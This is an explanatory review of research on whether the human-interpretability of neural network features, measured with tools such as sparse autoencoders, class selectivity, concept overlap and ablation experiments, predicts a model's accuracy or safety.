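# Does the human-interpretability of a model's internal features predict its competence or safety?

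## What makes an internal feature interpretable, and how is it measured?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Developers choose a training procedure but don't write the rules that the layers apply. Training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. Interpretability researchers look inside a network to try to work out what it has learned. Some parts match concepts people already have. For example, part of an image classifier may respond to dog snouts, or part of a language model to legal terms. Other parts match no concept that anyone can name.

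Two claims can rest on this contrast. The first is that a network whose parts people can understand is a better network, either more competent (it performs better on tasks, including on inputs from outside its training data) or safer (specified tests find less harmful, deceptive or misaligned behaviour). The second is that an observer can learn something useful about a network, good or bad, by reading its interpretable parts. The second could be true even if the first is false, because a defect can also be interpretable. Testing either claim requires a measure of how interpretable a part is, and researchers use several that do not measure the same thing.

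### Units, directions and features

The smallest part of a network that researchers usually examine is a unit. In most networks, a unit is a single neuron. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, a unit is a channel, the whole map of responses that one filter produces. Each unit has a number, its activation, for each input. The activations of a layer of 512 units therefore form a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of units, and the dot product of the activations with the direction measures how strongly that mixture is present. A single unit is a direction that lies along an axis.

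Directions matter because networks often seem to store ideas along them. In some early language systems, taking the numbers for "king", subtracting those for "man" and adding those for "woman" gave roughly the numbers for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when single units are worth examining. If the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, features are somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream of a transformer, the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, has no such function, so there is little reason to expect one coordinate of it to mean anything by itself.

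A feature is a unit or a direction that researchers treat as representing one thing, but "one thing" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues consider defining features as arbitrary functions of the input, as properties that humans understand, or as properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the last, and they distrust the second because a network that predicts protein folding might rely on a chemical structure that nobody understands yet. The second definition would also make every feature interpretable, leaving no uninterpretable features for comparison. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, keep the word "feature" for human-interpretable concepts but allow that networks also use concepts with no natural human description. Interpretability is more useful as a matter of degree, based on how well a person,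 or a language model standing in for one, can say what activates a feature and predict when it will activate.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

A monosemantic unit responds to one concept, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic units make networks hard to interpret, especially language models, in which Elhage and colleagues think monosemantic units are rare. They attribute polysemanticity to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere.

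Suppose a layer with two units has to store three features: a dog snout, the colour red and a left-facing curve. It could represent the snout as the direction (1, 0), red as (0, 1) and the curve as (0, −1). The first unit is monosemantic because it responds only to the snout, while the second is polysemantic because its activation rises for red and falls for the curve.

If a picture contains red but no snout or curve, the layer holds (0, 1). Its dot products with the three directions are 0 for the snout, 1 for red and −1 for the curve. The −1 is interference. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes it and leaves the correct values, 0, 1, 0. But if red and a curve appear together, the layer holds (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (0, 0), and neither feature can be detected.

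Whether the arrangement helps depends on how often such collisions happen. If red and curves each appear in one picture in ten, independently, they collide in one picture in a hundred. Features that are rarely present are called sparse, and sparsity keeps the interference from superposition low. The ReLU also matters. In the formula that Elhage and colleagues give for a network without one, if all three features are equally important, storing the third removes an error of 1 but adds interference of 2, so it never helps. They trained small networks with a ReLU on this problem and found that, as sparsity and importance vary, the best solution switches abruptly from dropping a feature to storing two as opposites.

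It is less certain that superposition explains polysemantic units in real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible causes of polysemantic units. Features may lie at an angle to the unit axes, or noise during training may lead a network to store information redundantly. A unit may therefore be uninterpretable because of the choice of axes rather than a shortage of dimensions.

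### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer's features are directions, and there are more of them than units, researchers need some way to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form, which in slightly different letters is:

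$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at one place in the network. The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix $W_E$ detects one pattern in $x$, the bias $b_E$ shifts the threshold for a match, and the ReLU zeroes anything below that threshold. The result, $z$, has one number for each dictionary entry, or latent, and is usually much longer than $x$. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

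The second line is the decoder. Each latent corresponds to one column of $W_D$, which is a direction in the original activation space. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's activation, sums the results and adds a constant, $b_D$, to produce $\hat{x}$, the attempted reconstruction of $x$.

The last line is the quantity that training minimises. Its first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. Its second term is a penalty on the sum of all the latents' activations, which keeps most latents at zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Designers also hold the columns of $W_D$ at a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without making $z$ any sparser, by shrinking every entry of $z$ and lengthening the columns to match. The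 penalty also weakens latents that ought to be fully active. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest activations.

For the two-unit layer above, an ideal SAE would have three latents whose columns are the three feature directions. Given a picture with only a curve, $x$ = (0, −1), it would produce $z$ = (0, 0, 1) and reconstruct $x$ exactly. Real SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, and a score computed on their latents cannot cover whatever the reconstruction leaves out. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) replaced the activations in the third layer of a small language model, Pythia-70M, with their SAE's reconstruction. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

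### Measures of interpretability

Philosophers have long failed to find necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) cites this as a reason to measure human judgements of interpretability rather than look for a definition. The measures in use vary widely in how much they rely on human judgement.

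**Overlap with labelled concepts.** Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears. For every unit they kept the locations where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, then compared those locations with the marked area for each concept:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

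A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect. This threshold is low. If a unit's strongest responses and the marked lamps each cover 100,000 pixels, an overlap of 8,000 is enough. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold does not change how networks rank. The limited set of labelled concepts is a more serious problem, because a unit that detects something obvious to any person scores badly if nobody labelled it.

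Forced-choice tests use human subjects and need no list of concepts. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) describes tests in which people judged, given some reference images, which of two new images would activate part of a network more strongly. In the version used in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), a participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chooses between two new ones. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5. In the basic version, both new images come from the extremes of the unit's activation range, so a high score is weak evidence about the middle, where most images fall. People can also sometimes choose correctly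 by elimination without understanding what the unit detects.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measures interpretability without giving participants a wrong answer to rule out. Participants study a feature through a synthetic image, nine real images and heatmaps of where it activates. Some then click where they expect the feature to activate in a new image. The score is the clicked pixel's percentile rank in that image's heatmap, rescaled so that a pixel of average activation earns 0.5. For example, if the average falls at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th earns 0.75 because it is halfway from the average to the top. Other participants write a short description of the feature. A model that compares text with images rates how well the description fits the images that activate the feature most strongly, and a second model rates how closely different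 people's descriptions agree.

These tests also depend on proxies. The heatmap estimates where the feature activates, and CLIP, the model that rates the descriptions, is also one of the six models under test. To check whether this affected the results, Colin and colleagues substituted six other raters, whose results correlated with the originals at between 0.74 and 0.94. Participants also reported how confident they felt, but across the six models confidence correlated only weakly with the quality of the descriptions (0.34 and 0.30 on the two ratings), so it is a poor substitute for testing whether people understand a feature.

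**Class selectivity.** This measure needs no human judges, only the class labels of the test images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, define it for a unit as:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

$\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation for its preferred class, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for its preferred class and 2 for the rest scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the unit has the same average response to every class, and 1 means it responds to only one class. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class scores low. A unit that detects fur would also score low, because many classes have fur, even though its function is easy to describe. Selectivity is therefore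 at best a stand-in for interpretability.

**Automated scores.** A dictionary of 65,000 latents is too large for human judges, so researchers use language models to score them. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the method in 2023. One model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other texts, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Cunningham and colleagues report the results for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "Legal terms and court case references", which sounds just as clear, scored 0.19.

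Karvonen and colleagues use a simpler version. A language model receives the description and 14 passages of text and predicts which passages activate the latent. Two passages have the highest activations, two are sampled in a way that favours high activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Suppose a latent activates on the apostrophe in "let's" and "Dave's" but not on the one in "don't", and its description is "apostrophes". The judge sees four passages that activate the latent and ten random ones, three of which contain "don't" or "won't". It correctly picks the four but wrongly adds the three, so it is right about 11 of the 14 and the description scores 0.79. A better description, "apostrophes before an s", would score 1. A useless description that led the judge to answer "no" every time would still score 0.71, because the judge would be right about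 the ten random passages. Scores of this kind therefore fall in the upper part of the scale and are not comparable with the correlations in the older method.

Both versions test whether a description predicts when a feature activates, but not what the feature does next. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the same description fits both. Conversely, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found a latent that makes a model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. It scored 0.6 on a test much like the one above. They propose scoring such latents by their effect on the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations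 of Neurons* (2023) likewise separates testing a description by observation from testing it by intervention, and reports high error rates for even the most confident of OpenAI's descriptions. Networks with random weights can also yield high automated scores.

### Interventions and rank correlation

To learn what a feature does, researchers change it. Ablation removes or neutralises part of a network to see what gets worse. Morcos and colleagues fix a unit's activation at zero. Fixing it at its average value did more damage in their networks, so results depend partly on the method. To ablate a direction, the experimenter subtracts the feature's contribution from the activations. When Cunningham and colleagues did this to a latent for apostrophes, the main effect was to make the model less likely to predict an "s" next. In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of the feature's direction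 to the activations, $x' = x + \alpha d$, to push the output towards a concept. Ablation shows whether the network was relying on the feature for a given input, whereas steering shows only that the feature can change the output, which a large enough push along almost any direction will do.

Studies often summarise the link between interpretability and some outcome with a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on interpretability and 2, 1, 4, 3 on accuracy. Spearman's coefficient (ρ) is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, here 0.6. Kendall's coefficient (τ) compares the order of each pair of models. Four of the six pairs are in the same order on both lists and two are not, so τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. Both coefficients run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, but they usually give different values for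 the same data, so a ρ from one study cannot be compared directly with a τ from another. Both are very uncertain in small samples. With six models, Colin and colleagues obtained a ρ of 0.71 between pointing scores and one measure of similarity to human judgements, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 11 per cent of the time.

### Three comparisons

Studies of whether interpretability correlates with good performance compare different things, so they answer different questions. Morcos and colleagues compare units inside one network, asking whether ablating the more selective ones harms performance more. Zimmermann and colleagues compare nine models, giving each an average score. Karvonen and colleagues compare more than 200 SAEs, many trained on the same layer of the same model.

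Invented figures show how the first two can disagree:

| Model | Model's accuracy | Unit | Unit's interpretability | Accuracy lost when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 0.6 | 1 point |
| A | 90% | 2 | 0.8 | 3 points |
| B | 80% | 1 | 0.7 | 1 point |
| B | 80% | 2 | 0.9 | 3 points |

Within each model, the more interpretable unit matters more, but model B is the less accurate model even though its units are more interpretable on average. Suppose two SAEs trained on model A have latents that average 0.75 and 0.85 on an automated interpretability score. Model A is 90 per cent accurate in both cases, so the difference in scores comes from the SAEs. Comparing SAEs trained on the same model therefore cannot show that more interpretable models perform better.

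*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that ablating units in a trained network shows whether selectivity affects that network's performance, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. A network could depend on its selective units after training but have performed just as well if it had never learned them.

Models are also hard to compare because they differ in many ways at once. Size, architecture or training data might affect both interpretability and performance, and this confounding could make the two correlate. The choice of features can also create or hide a correlation (a selection effect). Zimmermann and colleagues pick a random layer and then a random unit from it. Colin and colleagues take SAE latents from the end of each network, choose the three that contribute most to the prediction on each of 559 images, and exclude any that activate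 too widely. The first study therefore measures the interpretability of typical units from throughout the network, while the second measures that of influential latents from its final stage.

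## Do networks depend more on the units people can interpret?

If a network depends more on its interpretable units, removing them should hurt its performance more than removing other units. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers tested this on image classifiers, mostly using class selectivity as a proxy for interpretability. Summarising the first result for general readers, DeepMind (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" may be easier to understand but are no more important than confusing neurons with no obvious preference. Other researchers soon disputed what the experiment had shown.

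### The first ablation results

Morcos and colleagues removed (ablated) units one at a time from three networks, measured how much each removal raised the network's loss on test images, and compared that rise with the unit's selectivity. The smallest network classified handwritten digits (MNIST), another sorted small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes (ImageNet).

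In the digit network, the Spearman correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. The results were similar when Morcos and colleagues replaced selectivity with mutual information, which also counts the information a unit carries about several classes.

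Morcos and colleagues also found that networks which do poorly on new data depend more on individual directions. They shuffled the labels of some training images, so that a network could learn those labels only by memorising them, and then removed units in random order. Memorising networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. They reason that a memorising network has more to store and so uses more of its directions, which makes any random removal more likely to destroy information it uses. The effect also appeared without shuffled labels, as resistance to the removal of units correlated with test accuracy at 0.914 across 192 CIFAR-10 models with various training settings.

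Resistance to ablation is not a measure of interpretability. The link between the two came from comparing networks trained with and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activations using their average and spread over a batch of examples. Networks trained with it withstood ablation better and had less selective units. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance. But batch normalisation changes much else about training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of selectivity.

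### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the main result but objected to how harm was measured. They removed units from two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

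Overall accuracy changes little because each class contributes only 1/365 of the average. A fall of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by about 0.06 points, so a unit can be vital for recognising one kind of scene and still look unimportant on average. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on its worst-hit class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points.

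The largest of 365 changes in class accuracy will tend to look large partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues ran a control that addresses this, in which they rotated the layer's axes at random, removed one of the new directions and rotated back. Removing a unit damaged its worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did, so the unit axes carry specialised information. Overall accuracy differed only slightly between the two kinds of removal.

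Removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it tended to hurt the worst-hit class more. A unit's overlap with a labelled concept is a closer measure of interpretability than its selectivity. Removing units with more overlap also tended to hurt the worst-hit class more, though the correlation was weaker. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to concept units that contribute to many classes.

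Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when a unit was removed. They fitted a simple classifier to units from three trained copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. The classifier used each unit's overlap with about 1,200 labelled concepts and predicted the right class 38.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for guessing evenly among 365 classes. This supports the claim that an observer can learn something useful from an interpretable unit, even if such units do not matter more than others.

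Zhou and colleagues found less support for the idea that networks with interpretable units are better. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet reduced the class information in individual units but left accuracy about the same. They also applied dropout, which switches off units at random during training, to the last convolutional layer. The number of interpretable units there fell sharply, but accuracy fell by only 2 per cent.

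### What ablation can get wrong

Both sides relied on removing units from trained networks (ablation), which can understate a unit's importance. Suppose two units both detect waterfalls and either is enough. Removing one has no effect, but the network can no longer recognise waterfalls if both are removed. Testing every pair in a layer of 512 units would take 130,816 experiments, and the number rises steeply for larger groups. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey of research on language networks, lists this as a basic limitation of ablation.

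Differences in redundancy between layers can also reverse the correlation between selectivity and importance. For example, an early layer might have two units with selectivities of 0.2 and 0.3, whose individual removal lowers accuracy by 4 and 5 points, respectively. A highly redundant later layer might have two units with selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, whose removal lowers accuracy by only 0.1 and 0.2 points. Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more, but across all four units, the more selective ones appear less important.

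*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) gives evidence of this in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one layer, removing 70 neurons disabled the network, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. Another layer had a large surplus, since 100 of its neurons were enough for full accuracy. When the experimenters removed neurons cumulatively within one layer, those with the most information about the class, or the greatest selectivity, mattered most. Pooling the layers had produced the negative correlation between selectivity and importance. Pooling can't explain all of Morcos and colleagues' results, because they also calculated the correlation separately for each layer and still found a negative relationship in early ones.

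Experiments that removed groups of units were also inconclusive. *BEAN* (2019) reports an experiment that grouped neurons in the last hidden layer of a small digit classifier by preferred class and removed one group at a time. In ordinary networks, it showed no clear association between selectivity and importance to overall performance. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted each layer's units into 16 equal groups by how selective they were for a class and how active they were on average. They removed one group at a time and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of answers.

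In all four networks that Hayne and colleagues tested, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, it pushed "bookcase" down almost 300 places in the network's ranking of classes. Selectivity alone was a weak predictor because it grouped these units with selective ones that were rarely very active. The experiment also distinguished information that is present in a network from information the network uses. Hayne and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the class from a group's activations. The probes worked well on groups that responded much less to the class than to other images, but removing those groups did not impair the network's recognition of the class.

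A network can also compensate when it loses a part. Attention layers move information between positions in a text. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when experimenters ablated one of these layers in a language model, another layer made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that would have trained them to work with parts missing.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures such compensation for individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. If a head directly adds 2 to the score of the correct next word, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 1.5. Many heads in Pythia-1B, a small language model, showed this effect over a million tokens of text, and similar tests found it in models of other sizes and families. The repair was imperfect.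 It also occurred when heads in the last attention layer were removed, so later attention layers cannot fully explain it.

Ablation can exaggerate importance too. If a unit's activation is rarely near zero, fixing it at zero gives the following layers an input unlike any in training. The resulting errors may come from the strange value rather than from the missing information. Experimenters can instead use the unit's average activation or its activation on another input. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the unit's most common activation, and describes the choice of replacement value for language models as an unsolved problem.

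If these errors affected all units alike, they would mainly add noise. They are more serious if selective units tend to have more duplicates, or easier replacements, than other units. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. Researchers have to change the network's training to test that.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos did this in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They added selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

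$$L = L_{class} - \alpha\,\bar{s}$$

Here $L_{class}$ is the usual penalty for wrong classifications, and $\bar{s}$ is the network's mean selectivity. They averaged over the units in each layer first and then over layers, so that the wide later layers wouldn't dominate. They left out the output layer because it has to be selective. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity, and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. With $\alpha$ = −1, for example, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss.

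They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and trained ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Each setting had 20 runs from different random starting points. Reducing selectivity gave these results:

| Network | Reduction in mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
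| ResNet20 | By a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20 | By a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16 | By a factor of 5 | Fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16 | By a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1% |

In ResNet18, accuracy began to fall once mean selectivity dropped to about 0.10. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy much sooner. Even the smallest positive $\alpha$ that Leavitt and Morcos tried lowered accuracy significantly, and at $\alpha$ = 5 it was about 25 per cent. They checked whether inactivity on nearly every image had made the units selective, but most units were still active on at least 80 per cent of inputs when accuracy had already clearly fallen.

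The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single units to directions that combine several units. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. First, they compared the activations of penalised and ordinary networks with a measure that ignores rotations of the axes, and found differences that a rotation could not explain. Second, they searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest selectivity, and found that even this set became less selective as the penalty grew stronger.

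In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity available along the best directions hardly changed, so the penalty may have done little more there than move class information off the unit axes. The search also allowed only as many directions as there were units and could have missed features in superposition.

This experiment is stronger evidence than ablation about whether image classifiers need selective units, and it shows that these three need very little selectivity. It is weaker evidence that selectivity is harmful. A penalty can improve accuracy by limiting how closely a network fits its training data, whatever property it penalises. Rewarding selectivity also adds a second training goal that competes with classification, which may reduce accuracy in ways that naturally selective units do not.

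### Selectivity early in training

It is odd that networks learn so much selectivity if they can do without most of it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity as ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, the first full pass through the training images. It then fell over the next few epochs in early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

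They applied a strong penalty ($\alpha$ = −20) to the early and intermediate layers, starting at different times. When the penalty applied from the start of training, the network was significantly less accurate. When it began after the fifth epoch, or even after the first, the network was almost as accurate as one with no penalty. Extra selectivity in the early epochs did not help. With a weak penalty ($\alpha$ = −1), timing made little difference, which may be why Leavitt and Morcos could use mild penalties throughout training without harm.

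Ranadive and colleagues describe the selective units in the early and intermediate layers of a trained network as remnants of this phase. They speculate that the network is nearly linear at first, which lets later layers use crude class detectors in earlier layers as shortcuts. Their ablations only partly fit this account. Removing selective units did more harm early in training than later, but in the early and intermediate layers, removing random units did even more harm at every stage. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more harm than removing random ones throughout training.

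So a network may need selective units to learn and then largely stop relying on them. The interpretability of a finished network's units is therefore a poor guide to what the network needed during training.

### Class selectivity as a stand-in for interpretability

Meta AI (2020) described Leavitt and Morcos's work as a test of whether networks need easy-to-interpret neurons. That description assumes that selective neurons are easy to interpret. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, also by Leavitt and Morcos, criticised work on single neurons for relying too heavily on intuition, and this assumption is open to the same criticism.

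Units that respond to features shared by many classes, such as fur or edges, are easy to interpret but score low on class selectivity. The simplest of these features are most common in early layers, where Morcos and colleagues found that less selective units mattered more. Some of those important units may therefore have been easy to interpret.

There is some evidence that networks depend more on interpretable units. In a 2018 study that Leavitt and Morcos review, Ukita found that removing units that strongly preferred edges of one orientation reduced accuracy more than removing units with a weak preference. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, and that their conclusions might not apply to feature selectivity.

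High selectivity doesn't guarantee a full understanding of a neuron. *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis by Bocini (2025), examined ten neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. All ten had almost the maximum selectivity for their supposed concepts, so selectivity could not distinguish between them. Averaging selectivity with two other measures (the effect of changing the neuron and the stability of its response to altered images) explained about 20 percentage points more of the variation in how well people recognised the concept than selectivity alone did. However, ten neurons chosen for high selectivity are a narrow sample, and the stability measure already contained some human judgement because it counted only altered images that people could still recognise.

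People usually label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), found that these highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs that activate it more weakly are often very different. Ablation removes the neuron's whole effect, so a label based on the top activations may describe only a small part of what was removed. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) offers a better way to test whether a label describes what activates a neuron, but leaves a rigorous test of whether a label describes the neuron's effect on the output to future work.

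### Neurons that match a description

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used a measure closer to interpretability. They measured the overlap between a neuron's activations and labelled concepts, including combinations of concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not". With a single label, one neuron in a scene classifier appeared to detect bullrings. A longer formula, which included tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, showed that it detected sports grounds more generally. Formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average overlap from 0.059 to 0.099. In a random sample of 128 neurons, Mu and Andreas judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination and 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things.

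"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" measured how accurate the whole model was on inputs that activated each neuron, without ablating any neurons. In a ResNet-18 scene classifier trained on Places, neurons that better matched a logical formula of human-labelled concepts were active on inputs where the model was more accurate (r = 0.31). This relationship is modest, equivalent to about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between neurons. It also doesn't show that interpretable neurons caused the correct answers, because a clear detector for swimming pools may simply be active on pictures that are easy for any classifier to label.

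The second model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For this model, the better a formula matched a neuron, the worse the model did when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). This is because the available concepts were individual words, parts of speech and the degree of overlap between the two sentences, and a neuron that fits a short rule made from these has probably learned a shortcut. For example, one neuron favoured "contradiction" when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, a rule that works on many of the training examples but has little to do with logic.

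Mu and Andreas conclude that the relation between interpretability and performance depends on which concepts researchers search for. Longer formulas strengthened the positive correlation in the vision model, while short ones gave the clearest negative correlation in the language model. The language model result might have been different with a vocabulary of logical relations instead of words. Their shortcut neurons are a direct example of interpretable units that are useful to an observer because they expose a weakness.

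### Neurons compared with other directions

These studies all examine single units, which may not be the right things to compare. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* reports that some directions that combine neurons are more interpretable than individual neurons. If a network's features lie along such directions, we could learn little about the features from a weak link between the interpretability and importance of single neurons.

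Dey, Taylor and colleagues, in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which its activations vary most. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, it took 42 components to account for 80 per cent of the variation, compared with 2,782 neurons.

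To measure interpretability, Dey and colleagues arranged image patches in order along each direction and asked 22 people to tell the ordered sequence from a shuffled one. In every layer, people did better on average with components than with neurons. In most layers, removing the components with the most variation reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the neurons with the most variation.

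Here the more interpretable directions were also the more important ones, but the comparison favours components. They concentrate the variation in a few directions by design, so removing the top few erases more of the layer's activity than removing the same number of neurons. A person can also see that a sequence is in order without being able to say what it shows. Components may even show patterns that are absent from the data. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) cites several studies in which data with no oscillation produced oscillating components. Dey and colleagues' result shows that the choice of directions matters, but not that a network relies more on interpretable components than on uninterpretable ones. To show that, they would have had to compare components with similar variation but different interpretability.

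### Language models

Ranadive and colleagues note in their review that early results for language models conflict. Dalvi and colleagues found in 2019 that removing units selective for linguistic features harmed networks more than removing other units. In the same year, Donnelly and Roegiest removed a well-known "sentiment neuron", which tracks whether a product review is positive or negative, and found mixed effects. Neither result transfers easily to current models, which use a different architecture and can compensate for lost parts, as the evidence on self-repair shows.

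*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) takes an approach closer to that of Leavitt and Morcos, changing the training instead of only probing the finished model. The experimenters trained language models to ablate their own units, then used GPT-4o mini to give every neuron in one of these models an automated interpretability score. They report improved interpretability. But an average over all the neurons is a comparison between models, and it cannot show whether a model depends more on the neurons with the best descriptions. Researchers have since studied that question in sparse autoencoders by ablating and steering their latents.

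## Are more capable models more interpretable?

If interpretable features are a sign of a good model, more accurate models should have more of them. Ablation can't test this because it compares parts of a single network, so researchers have to score the interpretability of whole networks and check whether the scores rise with performance. Most such studies used image models, and their results depend heavily on how they scored interpretability.

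### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues showed that a layer can lose most of its interpretable units with no change in what the network does. They randomly rotated the space of 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of scenes, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The new units detected 80 per cent fewer distinct labelled concepts. Smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

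The rotation loses no information because a later layer can undo it. If $f$ turns an image $x$ into the layer's activations, $g$ turns those activations into an answer, and $Q$ is the rotation, then:

$$g(f(x)) = g(Q^{T} Q f(x))$$

A network that produces $Qf(x)$ and then applies $Q^T$ before $g$ gives the same answer as $g(f(x))$ for every image, because $Q^T$ undoes $Q$. Suppose one unit responds to lamps and another to beds, so that a lamp produces (1, 0) and a bed (0, 1). A 45-degree rotation turns these into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second unit now responds equally to lamps and beds, but the two units together still distinguish them.

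This proves that a network can be accurate without interpretable units, but accuracy and interpretability could still be correlated across trained networks. Training did not produce the rotated network, and the original had five times as many concept detectors, which suggests that training tends to align concepts with units.

The result also applies only to individual units. The rotation changes where the interpretable directions point but does not remove them. Rotating a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) encoder and decoder in the same way gives an SAE for the new layer with the same latent activations and reconstruction error. An interpretability score based on SAE latents would therefore be the same for both networks.

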